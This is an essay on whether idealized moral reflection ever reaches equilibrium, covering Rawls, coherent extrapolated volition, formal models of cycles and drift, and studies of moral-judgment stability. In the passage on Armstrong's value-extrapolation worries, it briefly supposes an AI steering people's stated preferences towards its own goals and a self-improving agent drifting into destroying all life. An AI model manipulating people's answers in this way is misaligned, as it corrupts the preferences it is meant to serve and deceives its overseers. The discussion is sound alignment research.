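# Idealized Moral Reflection That Never Settles: Endless Revision, Cycles and Drift

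## Reflection as a process, and what it means for it to settle

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgments about particular cases and their general principles to each other until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the search for it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Some theories go further and hold that what is right or valuable just is what a person would judge at the end of an ideal course of reflection. At least one proposal for artificial intelligence (AI) would have a machine predict that judgment and act on it. All of this assumes that ideal reflection has an end. A person with unlimited time and information might instead keep revising forever, and then it is unclear what the theories imply or what the machine should do.

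### Going back and forth

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as it applies to logic. People defend a particular inference by pointing to a rule that allows it, and they defend the rule by pointing to inferences they already accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless as long as people are willing to revise both, amending a rule when it leads to an inference they cannot accept and dropping an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

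John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, credits Goodman in a footnote and applies the same procedure to ethics. He starts from "considered judgments", which people make confidently, when they are not upset or frightened and do not stand to gain from the answer. One of his examples is that religious intolerance is unjust. People are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and on that question they look to principles for guidance. The principles have to fit the firm judgments, and where the two conflict, either may be revised.

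A person might accept that one must always save the largest number of lives, but also judge it wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others. She cannot keep both views. She may abandon the principle, narrow it, or decide that pushing the man is right after all. Any of these changes may disturb another of her judgments, so she has to look again. Rawls assumes that this back-and-forth eventually produces principles that match the judgments, and he calls that state "reflective equilibrium". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defined it as the end-point of a process of deliberation, which makes settling part of the definition.

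Reaching reflective equilibrium takes more work when a person considers more alternatives. In a narrow equilibrium, she considers only principles that roughly fit what she already thinks, and she smooths out the irregularities. Her sense of justice may change radically in a wide equilibrium, because she considers every principle she might plausibly adjust her judgments to fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls holds that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide version.

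### From a method to an authority

A person can use this method without believing that its result makes anything right. Moral realists hold that moral facts exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and they can treat careful reflection as a way to find those facts. For them, reflection that never settles counts against the method but doesn't make the facts any less definite.

Other views make value depend on the outcome of reflection. On an ideal-advisor theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would advise the actual person to want. Idealizing subjectivism, a more general view of the same family, holds that a thing has intrinsic value for someone exactly when that person would desire it, endorse it or otherwise care about it after an idealization procedure, such as learning all the facts and thinking everything through. On this view,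 the thing is valuable because the idealized person would care about it, and not independently of that. So if the procedure has no outcome, there is no further fact that it failed to find. Either nothing determines what is valuable for that person, at least on the questions that never settle, or the theory needs something else to replace the missing outcome.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned an idea of this kind into a goal for a very powerful AI. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. For harder matters, the AI would use a model of Fred's mind to work out what he would want after far more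 learning and growth.

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should follow this wish only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes support each other. It should also extrapolate and interpret the wish in the way people would want.

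Yudkowsky explains the phrase about convergence in terms of whether the AI can predict the result, though it reads like a demand that reflection come to rest. Some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions that people have not yet made, and where the course is unpredictable he wants the AI to leave the options open. He calls this unpredictability "spread". A volition that alternated forever between two positions would never settle, but it would have hardly any spread if the AI could work out the schedule. Spread can also be high in a volition that might settle permanently, if a coin toss decides which position it settles on. The definition of CEV therefore does not guarantee that reflection reaches an equilibrium, even though Yudkowsky has separate rules for volitions that are too uncertain or too contradictory to act on.

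### States, steps and trajectories

A little notation makes these views comparable. Let *s* be the state of a person's moral outlook at some moment. A revision step, *F*, is one round of reflection: it takes the state *s* and returns a revised state, *F*(*s*). Repeating the step gives a trajectory,

*s*, *F*(*s*), *F*(*F*(*s*)), *F*(*F*(*F*(*s*))), …

and an equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that a further step leaves unchanged:

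*F*(*s*) = *s*.

Fred's trajectory settles after one step. He wants box A, learns the missing fact, and then wants box B however much more he thinks, so the sequence is A, B, B, B. The idealizing views expect reflection on harder questions to settle too, and they treat the judgment it settles on as authoritative. Ideal-advisor theories also face the question of whether reflection settles. They seem to go straight to the fully informed advisor in one step, but she can reflect too, and her advice might change when she does.

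Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, worked out such an *F* in enough detail to run it on a computer. They fix a pool of sentences on some topic, together with the logical relations between them. A state is a pair: the set *C* of sentences to which the person is committed, and a theory *T*, a consistent set of principles from the same pool. A formula scores each state against the initial commitments *C*₀:

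*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A · account(*C*, *T*) + α_S · systematicity(*T*) + α_F · faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀)

"Account" measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. "Systematicity" is high when few principles imply many sentences, and "faithfulness" falls as the person drops or denies initial commitments. The three weights are non-negative and add up to one. The person alternates between two steps, first keeping the commitments fixed and picking the theory with the highest score, then keeping that theory fixed and picking the commitments with the highest score. The process stops when neither step changes anything.

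Every run of this model ends at a fixed point, but that point may not be the best state available. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "RE state" for a state that has the highest possible score and whose theory and commitments are consistent with each other. They prove that every fixed point has the highest score when the weight on account is zero or one, but leave open how far fixed points and full equilibrium states coincide in general.

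### What goes into a state

If *F* is to work from *s* alone, *s* must contain everything that affects the next revision. This obviously includes judgments and principles. The judgments may concern single cases or be as general as a first principle. According to the summary in Cunningham's *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), Norman Daniels adds relevant background theories, which makes the state a triple. For example, a person's theory of what makes someone the same person over time can affect which principles of justice they find acceptable.

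A list of verdicts probably still leaves out too much, and *s* should also record how strongly a person holds each judgment. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example with ten cases and two rival principles, P and Q. A person agrees with all ten of P's verdicts, but only weakly. She agrees with just one of Q's verdicts, but is completely sure of it. If she follows Rawls and discards every judgment in which she has little confidence before starting, Q is the only principle with any support left. If she keeps them all, P is a serious candidate. Knight concludes that weak judgments should be allowed into the process.

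The state may also need to include some of the history of the reflection. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the score depends on the initial commitments at every stage, so the state must include them. Philosophers disagree about whether initial commitments should have this lasting role. Some give them a weak presumption in their favour, while others allow for something like a religious conversion, after which the old judgments have no special standing. Memory can also change the state. Someone who returns to a verdict she once gave up, and remembers why she gave it up, holds the same verdict in a different state. Whether she is going round in circles depends on whether the memory affects what she does next.

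It is an open question whether *s* is the state of one person or of a group. Cunningham reads Rawls as describing something people do together by exchanging reasons, and CEV includes the effects people would have on one another as they grew. In both accounts, the trajectory belongs to a group.

### What the simple picture leaves out

A fixed *F* and a known starting state determine the whole trajectory. Some philosophers think moral reflection works this way, or should. Knight describes Michael DePaul's distinction between conservative and radical versions of reflective equilibrium. In the conservative version, a person's initial judgments and degrees of commitment to them determine every revision, so once these are known, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, people may revise wherever reflection leads them, and experiences other than philosophical argument can legitimately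 change their minds. Knight's example is a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, which has no philosophical content but might correct a white middle-class man's outlook. DePaul and Knight both favour the radical version, and it is hard to see why an ideal reflector should be immune to such experiences. If so, the next state depends on both the present state *s* and new input *x*, and the function should be written *F*(*s*, *x*).

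The outcome of reflection can also depend on chance. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fred spent years learning enough to write the code of an AI, versions of Fred on different branches of history would probably write different AIs. Two revisions may also be equally good. In such cases, a revision step can lead to several possible next states, each with its own probability.

The deepest complication is that people also revise how they revise. Someone may come to trust her intuitions less, or to care more about simplicity, and then resolve the same clash between a judgment and a principle differently. CEV explicitly allows its extrapolation procedure to rewrite or replace itself. The notation still works if the state includes the current rule, so that each step applies the rule to the judgments and to the rule itself. An equilibrium is then harder to reach, because the step must leave both unchanged.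 Yudkowsky sets a condition of this sort when he requires the procedure to be "consistent under reflection", meaning that it should count only the desires the person would want it to count. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky would leave it out of Fred's volition. Whether anything can end the checking of rules by further rules is a separate problem.

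### Rawls's doubts

Soon after defining reflective equilibrium in section 4 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls adds that "this equilibrium is not necessarily stable", a remark the revised edition keeps word for word. In his view, further examination of the conditions under which people should choose principles can upset the equilibrium, and so can a particular case that leads someone to revise a judgment. He claims only that people who reach it have, for the time being, done what they can to make their convictions coherent.

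In the notation, this makes the equilibrium a fixed point of a limited *F*, a step of reflection that reviews only the cases and arguments already considered. If the step also includes a search for new cases, the same state may no longer be a fixed point. To have authority, an equilibrium would have to remain fixed under this larger *F*.

The wide equilibrium of section 9 seems built to do that, since a person who has weighed every possible principle and every relevant argument has nothing left to be surprised by. Rawls doubts that anyone can reach it, because the idea of "all" the relevant arguments may not be well defined and, even if it is, nobody could examine each of them. He then asks whether such an equilibrium exists and, if so, whether it is unique and whether people could reach it. He says the starting judgments or the course of reflection might affect "the resting point, if any".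 He does not pursue these questions because he considers them far beyond our reach. That was reasonable for his purposes, since a provisional equilibrium is enough to compare a handful of known conceptions of justice. But a provisional equilibrium is not enough for a theory on which the final equilibrium constitutes what is valuable.

### Three ways of never settling

Reflection fails to terminate when every stage is followed by some later change. This can happen in three quite different ways, which can be illustrated using a single number for each stage.

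In an unending approach, revision never stops but the state gets closer and closer to some particular state, as in

1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …

Suppose the number is the extra weight that a person gives to her compatriots over foreigners, and that she halves it on every round of reflection. She gets ever closer to complete impartiality but never reaches it. With *F*(*s*) = *s*/2, the limit of 0 is also an equilibrium, since half of zero is zero. But a limit need not be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that *F* halves every positive number but sends 0 back to 1, perhaps because she would find complete impartiality intolerable once she reached it. Her trajectory is the same as before, but it now approaches a state that she would reject.

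In a cycle, the same states come round again in the same order:

0, 1, 0, 1, …

Here *F*(*s*) = 1 − *s*, where 0 can represent rejecting a principle and 1 accepting it. If those are the only options, there is no equilibrium. If the person can also accept the principle to some degree, 1/2 is an equilibrium, because 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. But someone who starts at 0 never reaches it. Rawls was right to ask separately whether an equilibrium exists and whether a person can reach it.

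Drift is revision that keeps moving without coming back to an earlier state or approaching any one state:

0, 1, 2, 3, …

The rule *F*(*s*) = *s* + 1 has no equilibrium. Drift can also stay within a fixed range. If we start at 0, repeatedly add the square root of 2 and keep only the part after the decimal point, we get 0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657 and so on. This sequence stays between 0 and 1 but never repeats or converges. Drift can continue even when the changes shrink. In the sequence 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, …, each step is smaller than the last, but the total still grows past every number. So knowing only that a person's revisions are getting smaller is not enough to conclude that their views will settle.

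For a fixed *F* without chance or new input, these patterns cover every case of non-termination. If a state recurs, the same states must follow it as before, so the result is a cycle. If no state recurs, the trajectory either approaches some state or does not. The argument fails with chance or new input, because a person can then return to an earlier state and move from it to a different one than before.

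Distinguishing an unending approach from drift also requires a measure of how close two moral outlooks are, and moral outlooks have no built-in one. The simplest option is to count disagreements. But if an outlook is a set of yes-or-no answers to a finite list of questions, the smallest possible change is one answer, so changes cannot keep shrinking forever and an unending approach is impossible. Drift is also impossible, because there are only finitely many outlooks to visit. With twenty questions there are 1,048,576 outlooks, and a trajectory under a fixed *F* must either settle or start repeating within that many steps. Unending approach and drift require a richer description of outlooks, such as one with degrees of confidence or an infinite list of questions.

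### Several equilibria, and equilibria with gaps

Two other troubles are easy to confuse with non-termination. One is that reflection may settle in different places depending on where it starts. Let *F* round a number to the nearest whole number. A person who starts at 0.3 settles at 0 and a person who starts at 0.7 settles at 1, each in one step. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of them. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) reports a milder result from simulations, in which the process increased agreement but did not yield a unique output.

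An idealizing subjectivist can accept much of this, since the theory already makes value relative to persons. It is more awkward if the same person would reach different views depending on which books she read first. Even then, she would keep any of these views once she reached it, and the difficulty is choosing among them. When reflection from a given starting point never settles, it reaches no view that she would keep. The same *F* can have both defects, settling on different views from some starting points and cycling from others.

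The other problem is that an equilibrium can have gaps. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the commitments and the theory can each leave some sentences in the pool undecided. A person could have a fully settled view of promises and lies that implies nothing about what people owe to future generations, and further reflection might never fill the gap. A machine that acted on her equilibrium would have no instructions about future generations, but it could rely on the instructions it did have. If her reflection instead never ended, she might have a definite and confident answer about future generations at every stage, but the machine could not take any of those answers as final.

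## Revision without end: further checks, new considerations and drift

Someone who revises her own rules of reflection can ask whether those rules passed a good enough test, and then ask the same about the test. If she can always ask again, her reflection may never finish. It may also continue forever because she keeps encountering new arguments, or because nothing keeps her views stable and they drift.

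### Checking the checks

Suppose an idealizing subjectivist wants to know whether it is wrong to eat animals. She must first specify the ideal reflection that would decide the answer. She might start with a year of undisturbed thought and access to all the facts. But she could make mistakes in that year that she would catch if she had ten. She could also have a hundred copies of herself check every step of her reasoning, and another hundred check the work of the first. She can always describe a more thorough procedure, and it seems arbitrary to let a less thorough one decide the answer.

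A moral realist has an easier time because he can accept some risk of error and stop when further checking is no longer worth the trouble. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes stopping once the expected improvement no longer justifies another *N* years of searching for a more consistent morality. This rule suits anyone with limited time, but ideal reflection uses up no time or resources, so the rule never ends it. The subjectivist also cannot accept a risk of error as the realist does, because on her view only the verdict of a better procedure can make an answer wrong.

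She could try to end the regress by using whatever procedure she trusts now. But then she could not correct that trust, yet if she learned that the procedure would lead her to stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that she had trusted the wrong one. She could instead look for a procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass, since successful brainwashing leaves its victims grateful for it. Yudkowsky's condition that an extrapolation be consistent under reflection has the same problem if nothing else constrains the result. Otherwise she can only hope that all sufficiently thorough procedures agree, so that it doesn't matter which she picks.

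The regress is less damaging than it first looks, because whether she keeps revising depends on what the checks find. Her verdicts on eating animals after one, two, three and more levels of checking form a sequence *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, … that has no last member but may still stop changing. If every level from the third onwards returns "wrong", her judgment is eventually stable, and she reaches the same verdict whether she stops at level three or level three million. If the verdicts keep alternating, she has no stable judgment, and her verdict depends on where she stops.

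The timing of the checks also matters. If each step takes effect at once and she reviews it later, her views can change. But if a check must approve each step before it takes effect, and the check consists of further steps that also need approval, she never gets past her starting point. Her unchanged views are then formally a fixed point, though they have survived no scrutiny. An equilibrium has authority only if the revision step that leaves it unchanged includes some reflection.

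### New arguments and new cases

A person whose procedure for moral reflection is fully settled may still never run out of considerations to apply it to. Rawls doubted that "all" the relevant arguments formed a well-defined collection. Anyone can vary a hypothetical case indefinitely, new technologies raise new questions, and a mind that grows during idealization can form thoughts it couldn't form before. Some of these considerations do change people's minds. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong 2022) cites experiments in which some people gave up a moral belief after meeting a compelling counter-argument, and other experiments in which people dropped a judgment because it clashed with a principle they held.

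An ideal advisor who has full information from the start still faces this problem, because she has to think each argument through, and her response to one may suggest another.

However, new considerations do not always overturn old ones. Suppose she meets one new moral question every day, answers it, and never takes an answer back. Her outlook changes every day forever, so she never reaches an equilibrium, but every answer she gives is final. Once she has answered a question about promises, we can treat that answer as her settled view, even if she is still working on the ethics of terraforming Mars.

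The trouble comes from new considerations that upset old answers, and even an unlimited supply of these chances to revise need not produce unlimited revision. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the *n*th new consideration overturns something she already believes, and suppose that these events are independent. If *p*ₙ = 1/*n*, the expected number of upsets is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which is about 7.5 after a thousand considerations and 14.4 after a million, and grows without limit. With probability one, she never stops revising. If *p*ₙ = 1/*n*², the expected number of upsets over her whole infinite career is only about 1.64, and with probability one there is a last one. In both cases the arguments never run out and each new one is less likely to matter than the one before. The difference lies in how fast their power to surprise her falls.

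It would be hard to tell from her record which case she was in. With *p*ₙ = 1/*n*, the probability that she gets from consideration 1,000 to consideration 2,000 without an upset is exactly one half, so a long stretch without upsets is poor evidence that she has reached an equilibrium.

### Stopping a long way from the start

Reflection may also stop only after moving very far from its starting point, which Armstrong thinks is the greater danger. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, he argues that "current human values" are too indefinite to serve as a goal, because people have not thought hard about most situations and because they change with experience. Some process has to extrapolate the values, and most proposed processes end when their current state passes a test, such as *F*(*s*) = *s*. Armstrong calls such tests local because they ignore both the starting point and the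 route.

He gives several examples of bad endings that pass. A society of lotus-eaters pursues hedonism until everyone is in a stupor and nobody wants to wake. Competition leads uploads (digital copies of human minds) to hand over more and more of their thinking until no one is left to object. In his own variant of Yudkowsky's CEV, a moderately altruistic being improves itself through a series of reasonable steps and ends up destroying all life. And if an AI defines human preferences as people's answers to its questions, it can steer people towards answers that suit its goals.

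Armstrong illustrates how this happens with a game for two players, each of whom names a number between 0 and 1,000,000. Both start at 1,000,000 and take turns to change their numbers until neither wants to. They are greedy and look no further than the next payoff. As he words the rules, the player with the highest number gets that much in euros, and the player with the strictly lowest number gets that much plus two. Read literally, this stalls after one move, because the player still at 1,000,000 gets 1,000,000 euros and would get exactly the same by undercutting to 999,998. The descent that Armstrong describes does follow if both players get the *lower* of the two numbers and whoever named it gets two euros extra, which is close to a game that economists call the traveller's dilemma. Play then goes like this:

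| Move | A's number | B's number | A gets (€) | B gets (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A undercuts | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 999,999 |
| B undercuts | 999,999 | 999,998 | 999,998 | 1,000,000 |
| A undercuts | 999,997 | 999,998 | 999,999 | 999,997 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each move gains the mover one euro. After a million moves the players reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by moving again, and their combined money has fallen from two million euros to two. With a larger range they would lose more before stopping, and with no lowest number they would keep choosing lower numbers forever, which is drift in the strict sense. Armstrong concludes that a local test doesn't limit how far an extrapolation can go or how bad the result can be.

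In the earlier post on friendly AI, Armstrong adds that mistakes tend to make reflection settle too soon. Someone who cares about both cultural preservation and individual freedom must strike a hard balance. If she drops one of the two at any point, the conflict disappears, and nothing in her remaining values is likely to bring the lost one back. A view may therefore be settled only because it has lost the values that were hard to reconcile.

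### Three remedies and some objections

One of Armstrong's remedies is to penalise the extrapolation for moving away from its starting point, our present values. Nobody can define those values exactly, but he thinks that some outcomes are clearly further from them than others. A universe devoted to making paperclips is very far away, one devoted to making money is quite far, and one in which recognisable human beings do recognisably human things is much closer. The computer model of Beisbart and colleagues already includes something similar, a term that rewards faithfulness to initial commitments. In the number game, a penalty of more than one euro for each unit below 1,000,000 would prevent the first move, but it would also prevent a small improvement that required a large change.

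Armstrong would also remove the influence of any agent inside the process that could steer it towards a result the agent has chosen. He considers this a partial remedy, because it replaces a directed process with a random walk.

He is less confident in the third remedy, which is to restrict the methods of extrapolation, for example by forbidding an AI to coerce people or allowing it only relaxed conversation. Anyone who could define "coercion" precisely would be close to solving the original problem. The restrictions are also based on experience with humans, who can seldom change each other's deepest values by talking. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation amounts to brainwashing.

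One commenter on the stopping-properties post objected that a large change in values is not necessarily a bad one. A person's values could be pictured as a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. She might care greatly about the first ten, such as preventing intense suffering, and not mind what happens to the other ninety. Her values could then move any distance along those ninety without anything going badly wrong in her own view. Armstrong questioned whether the ninety really counted as her values. The commenter answered that he enjoyed literature and valued democracy, but would be content with descendants who had neither, so long as they were happy and did not suffer much.

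The exchange turned to how anyone could measure the distance. A simple count of the values that two people do not share gives no firm answer, because one can enlarge it just by listing more values. Armstrong suggested treating each set of values as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and defining the distance from *U* to *V* as

*d*(*U*, *V*) = E[*U* | an agent maximises *U*] − E[*U* | an agent maximises *V*].

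This is what someone with values *U* would expect to lose if an agent pursuing *V* replaced one pursuing *U*. The distance from *U* to *V* can differ from the distance from *V* to *U*, but the measure answers the first objection, since changes that lose nothing by the standards of *U* add no distance. But it needs a definite *U* to start from. Armstrong admits that this assumption is false, and his argument began from the claim that present values are not definite.

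Another commenter noted that a measure based on what values imply we should do would depend on the resources needed to produce different goods. If a flourishing life took only a thousand times as many resources to produce as pleasure, values that implied filling the universe with pleasure might be very distant from ours. If it took a million times as many, values quite close to ours might imply the same thing.

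A further objection was that stability has little to do with what is wrong in Armstrong's examples. Most people today don't want to become lotus-eaters or to outsource their minds, and a future that oscillated between the two would be about as bad as either. This seems right. It means that a process that never settles can still lead somewhere terrible, and that an equilibrium isn't objectionable merely because the process stopped there. Armstrong's complaint about local tests still holds, because the test that stops the process doesn't show whether the result is good.

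### How far a random walk goes

Armstrong's second remedy leaves reflection with no direction, and a simple model gives an idea of how far it would then wander. Let a person's position on some moral question be a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each revision, with equal probability. Call the individual changes *X*₁, *X*₂, … and the position after *n* steps *S*ₙ = *X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ. The average position is 0, but that only means that up and down cancel over many such people. To find the typical distance from the start, square the position. This gives *n* terms of the form *X*ᵢ², each equal to 1, and many products of two different steps, which average zero because the steps are independent. Therefore

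E[*S*ₙ²] = *n*,

and the typical distance, taken as the square root of this average, is √*n*. It is 10 after a hundred revisions, 100 after ten thousand and 1,000 after a million. The distance grows more and more slowly, but it has no ceiling. As a commenter on Erdil's *Optional stopping* (2022) notes, a walk of this kind will eventually hit any finite value you care to name, with probability one.

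A one-dimensional random walk will also return to 0 again and again, so it is not drift in the strict sense. In three or more dimensions a random walk usually is drift, because it will probably never return to its starting point. The chance of return is about 34% on a three-dimensional grid and lower in higher dimensions. Moral outlooks differ in many respects, so a person who revised hers at random would probably leave her original outlook for good.

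A slight bias makes a large difference in the long run. If each step goes up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, the average position after *n* steps is 0.02*n*. For the first 2,500 steps, that average is smaller than the random spread. After a million steps, it is 20,000, while the spread is about 1,000. This is why Armstrong worries about even very mild pressure on an extrapolation, and why removing the pressure helps so much even though the wandering continues.

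His first remedy can limit the wandering. Suppose that before each random step the person moves a tenth of the way back towards her starting point. If *v* is the average squared distance in the long run, it must satisfy *v* = 0.81*v* + 1, so *v* is about 5.3 and the typical distance levels off at about 2.3, however long she reflects. She never reaches an equilibrium, but an AI that acted on her views could rely on them to stay near where they started. The drawback is that the pull also works against good revisions. Someone brought up to think slavery acceptable would stay fairly close to that view however long he reflected.

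### Do actual moral judgments wander?

Psychologists have tested whether people's moral judgments are stable by asking the same questions again. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had 122 adults judge dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean that their relative positions had stayed exactly the same. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect such answers. People largely kept their relative positions, and consistency was close to perfect once the researchers combined each person's answers.

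Individual answers are less steady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and repeated them 6 to 8 days later. They found the same overall correlation, 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72). On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those who crossed it moved an average of 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. The share who crossed ranged from 8% (5% to 11%) in a case about a transplant to 20% (16% to 26%) in one about gas, and was 10% (7% to 14%) in one about pushing someone off a footbridge.

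If people had reversed their judgments because they had thought of better reasons, most of the changes should have lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by questioning 241 participants a third time. The odds of reversing a judgment between the second and third sessions were about five times as high if the person had already reversed it between the first two (odds ratio 4.94, interval 3.59 to 6.85). About 16% of participants reported that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but they made only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that reasons did not easily explain the changes, and that people's answers to two general morality questionnaires were about as stable as their answers to dilemmas.

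Many of these people probably found the cases close and answered differently on different days. With such random error around a fixed view, two answers a month apart should differ, on average, no more than two answers a day apart. In a random walk, the average squared difference between two answers grows in proportion to the time between them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this comparison. Its 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which came up twice in every session. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024), used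 a similar design with ten sessions but far fewer people.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). This is some evidence of movement, though two weeks is too short to tell whether it continues. The researchers also added up the changes, from session to session, in the weight people gave to each feature of the patients. This total can only increase, and someone who goes back and forth scores as high as someone who moves steadily away. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have formed a clearer view or been tired, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. They therefore leave open whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preferences, her later ones or some combination.

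Training in philosophy does not seem to make moral judgments steadier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One set of cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. Order affected all the groups' judgments by a similar amount, and it substantially affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, the same researchers (2015) made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order and wording. Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers too, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in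 Moral Judgments*.

None of this is strong evidence that ideal reflection would go on forever. Most participants in the retest studies only answered the same questions again. A proper revision step would have had them compare their answers, look for an explanation of the difference, and decide which to keep. An ideal reflector would not be tired, would remember last week's answer, and could consider a set of cases in every possible order once she knew that order influenced her. She might still fail to correct for it, as the philosophers did, but a forced delay in a questionnaire is very different from ideal reflection. Even if order effects persisted, they would show only that people can arrive at different principles from the same cases, and each person might still keep her own principles.

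Stable answers would not prove much either. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people regard as moral tend to hold up when someone challenges them directly. That might be because the attitudes are well founded, or because people don't listen to challenges to their moral convictions.

Short-run instability matters more for where an extrapolation begins. If one person in seven gives the opposite answer to a dilemma a week later, a machine that records someone's judgments on a single day may start from answers she would reverse the following week. Armstrong warns in the earlier post that noise near the start of a long process can cause great divergence by the end.

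### Progress without an endpoint

A pragmatist might say that the search for a final state was a mistake. Medicine improves by dealing with particular diseases, and doctors don't need a conception of perfect health to know that the smallpox vaccine was an advance. Morality might improve in the same way, by dealing with particular problems such as slavery or religious persecution, with each solution creating new problems. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* similarly observes that societies have never reached a final set of values, and that if values adapt to circumstances, they will keep changing as long as circumstances do. So perhaps people should ask what they want the process of change to be like, rather than where it should end.

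This helps with many practical decisions. A hospital committee that has to choose between two kidney patients this afternoon can use its best view so far, which avoids the known faults of earlier views, and review its policy next year. Like Rawls with his provisional equilibrium, the committee only needs to compare a few available views.

The pragmatist's advice helps less if the committee has good reason to expect to change its mind next month and change back the month after. The best view so far then favours one patient in March and the other in April, and the committee can't reverse a transplant. An idealizing subjectivist faces a more basic difficulty. She wanted to know what makes one choice right for her, and the pragmatist has told her how to carry on without an answer. She could adopt the pragmatist's view of value, but she would then be giving up her own theory.

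The pragmatist also needs a way to tell progress from mere change. If people judge each step by the outlook it led to, almost any process will count as progress. In the number game, every move was an improvement for the player who made it, yet after a million moves the pair had lost nearly everything. If people instead judge by a fixed list of problems to solve, they can easily condemn the game, but the list is then a part of their outlook that reflection never revises. A pragmatist who lets people revise the list as well has to explain why the latest version should determine whether things have got better.

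Another commenter on the same post describes a person who improves her life step by step, through fame, company or drugs, and prefers each stage to the one before. Eventually she compares her life directly with the one she started from and prefers the original. If she went back, she would have the same reasons as before to take the first step.

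## Cycles between rival positions

The person who preferred each new stage of her life to the one before, but preferred her original life to the last stage, is in a cycle if she goes back and starts again. Even without carelessness or bad luck, a person with a fixed way of revising and finitely many outlooks to choose from will either settle or end up in a cycle, and every judgment that keeps the cycle going may look reasonable.

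### Why a finite outlook settles or repeats

Suppose there are *N* possible states and the revision step *F* depends only on the present state. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*ₙ the state after *n* steps. After *N* steps the trajectory contains *N* + 1 entries, but there are only *N* different states, so some state must have occurred twice. Let *s*ⱼ be the first entry that repeats an earlier one, and let *s*ᵢ be the entry it repeats. Since *F* gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state,

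*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ᵢ) = *F*(*s*ⱼ) = *s*ⱼ₊₁.

The same reasoning gives *s*ᵢ₊₂ = *s*ⱼ₊₂, and so on. From stage *i* onwards, the trajectory repeats every *p* = *j* − *i* steps. If *p* = 1, the person has reached a fixed point. If *p* is larger, she is in a cycle of *p* different states. Either way, she never returns to the states she passed through before stage *i*.

This doesn't make a fixed point likely. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 outlooks. If *F* sends each of them to an outlook picked at random, the first repetition comes after about 1,280 steps on average. The trajectory is then equally likely to land on any of the outlooks it has visited, and it reaches a fixed point only if it lands on the most recent one, which has a chance of about 0.12%. Nobody revises at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people settle. But any reason to expect them to settle has to come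 from how they revise, not just from the fact that they have finitely many possible views.

The proof also provides a test for cycles. If the state at step 40 is exactly the same as at step 37, and the state at step 38 was different, the person will repeat those three steps forever. An observer can detect a cycle without a full record by simulating two copies of the person from the same start, with one taking two steps for every step the other takes. The copies will coincide once the slower one is in the cycle and has taken a multiple of *p* steps. One further step shows whether they met at a fixed point or in a longer cycle.

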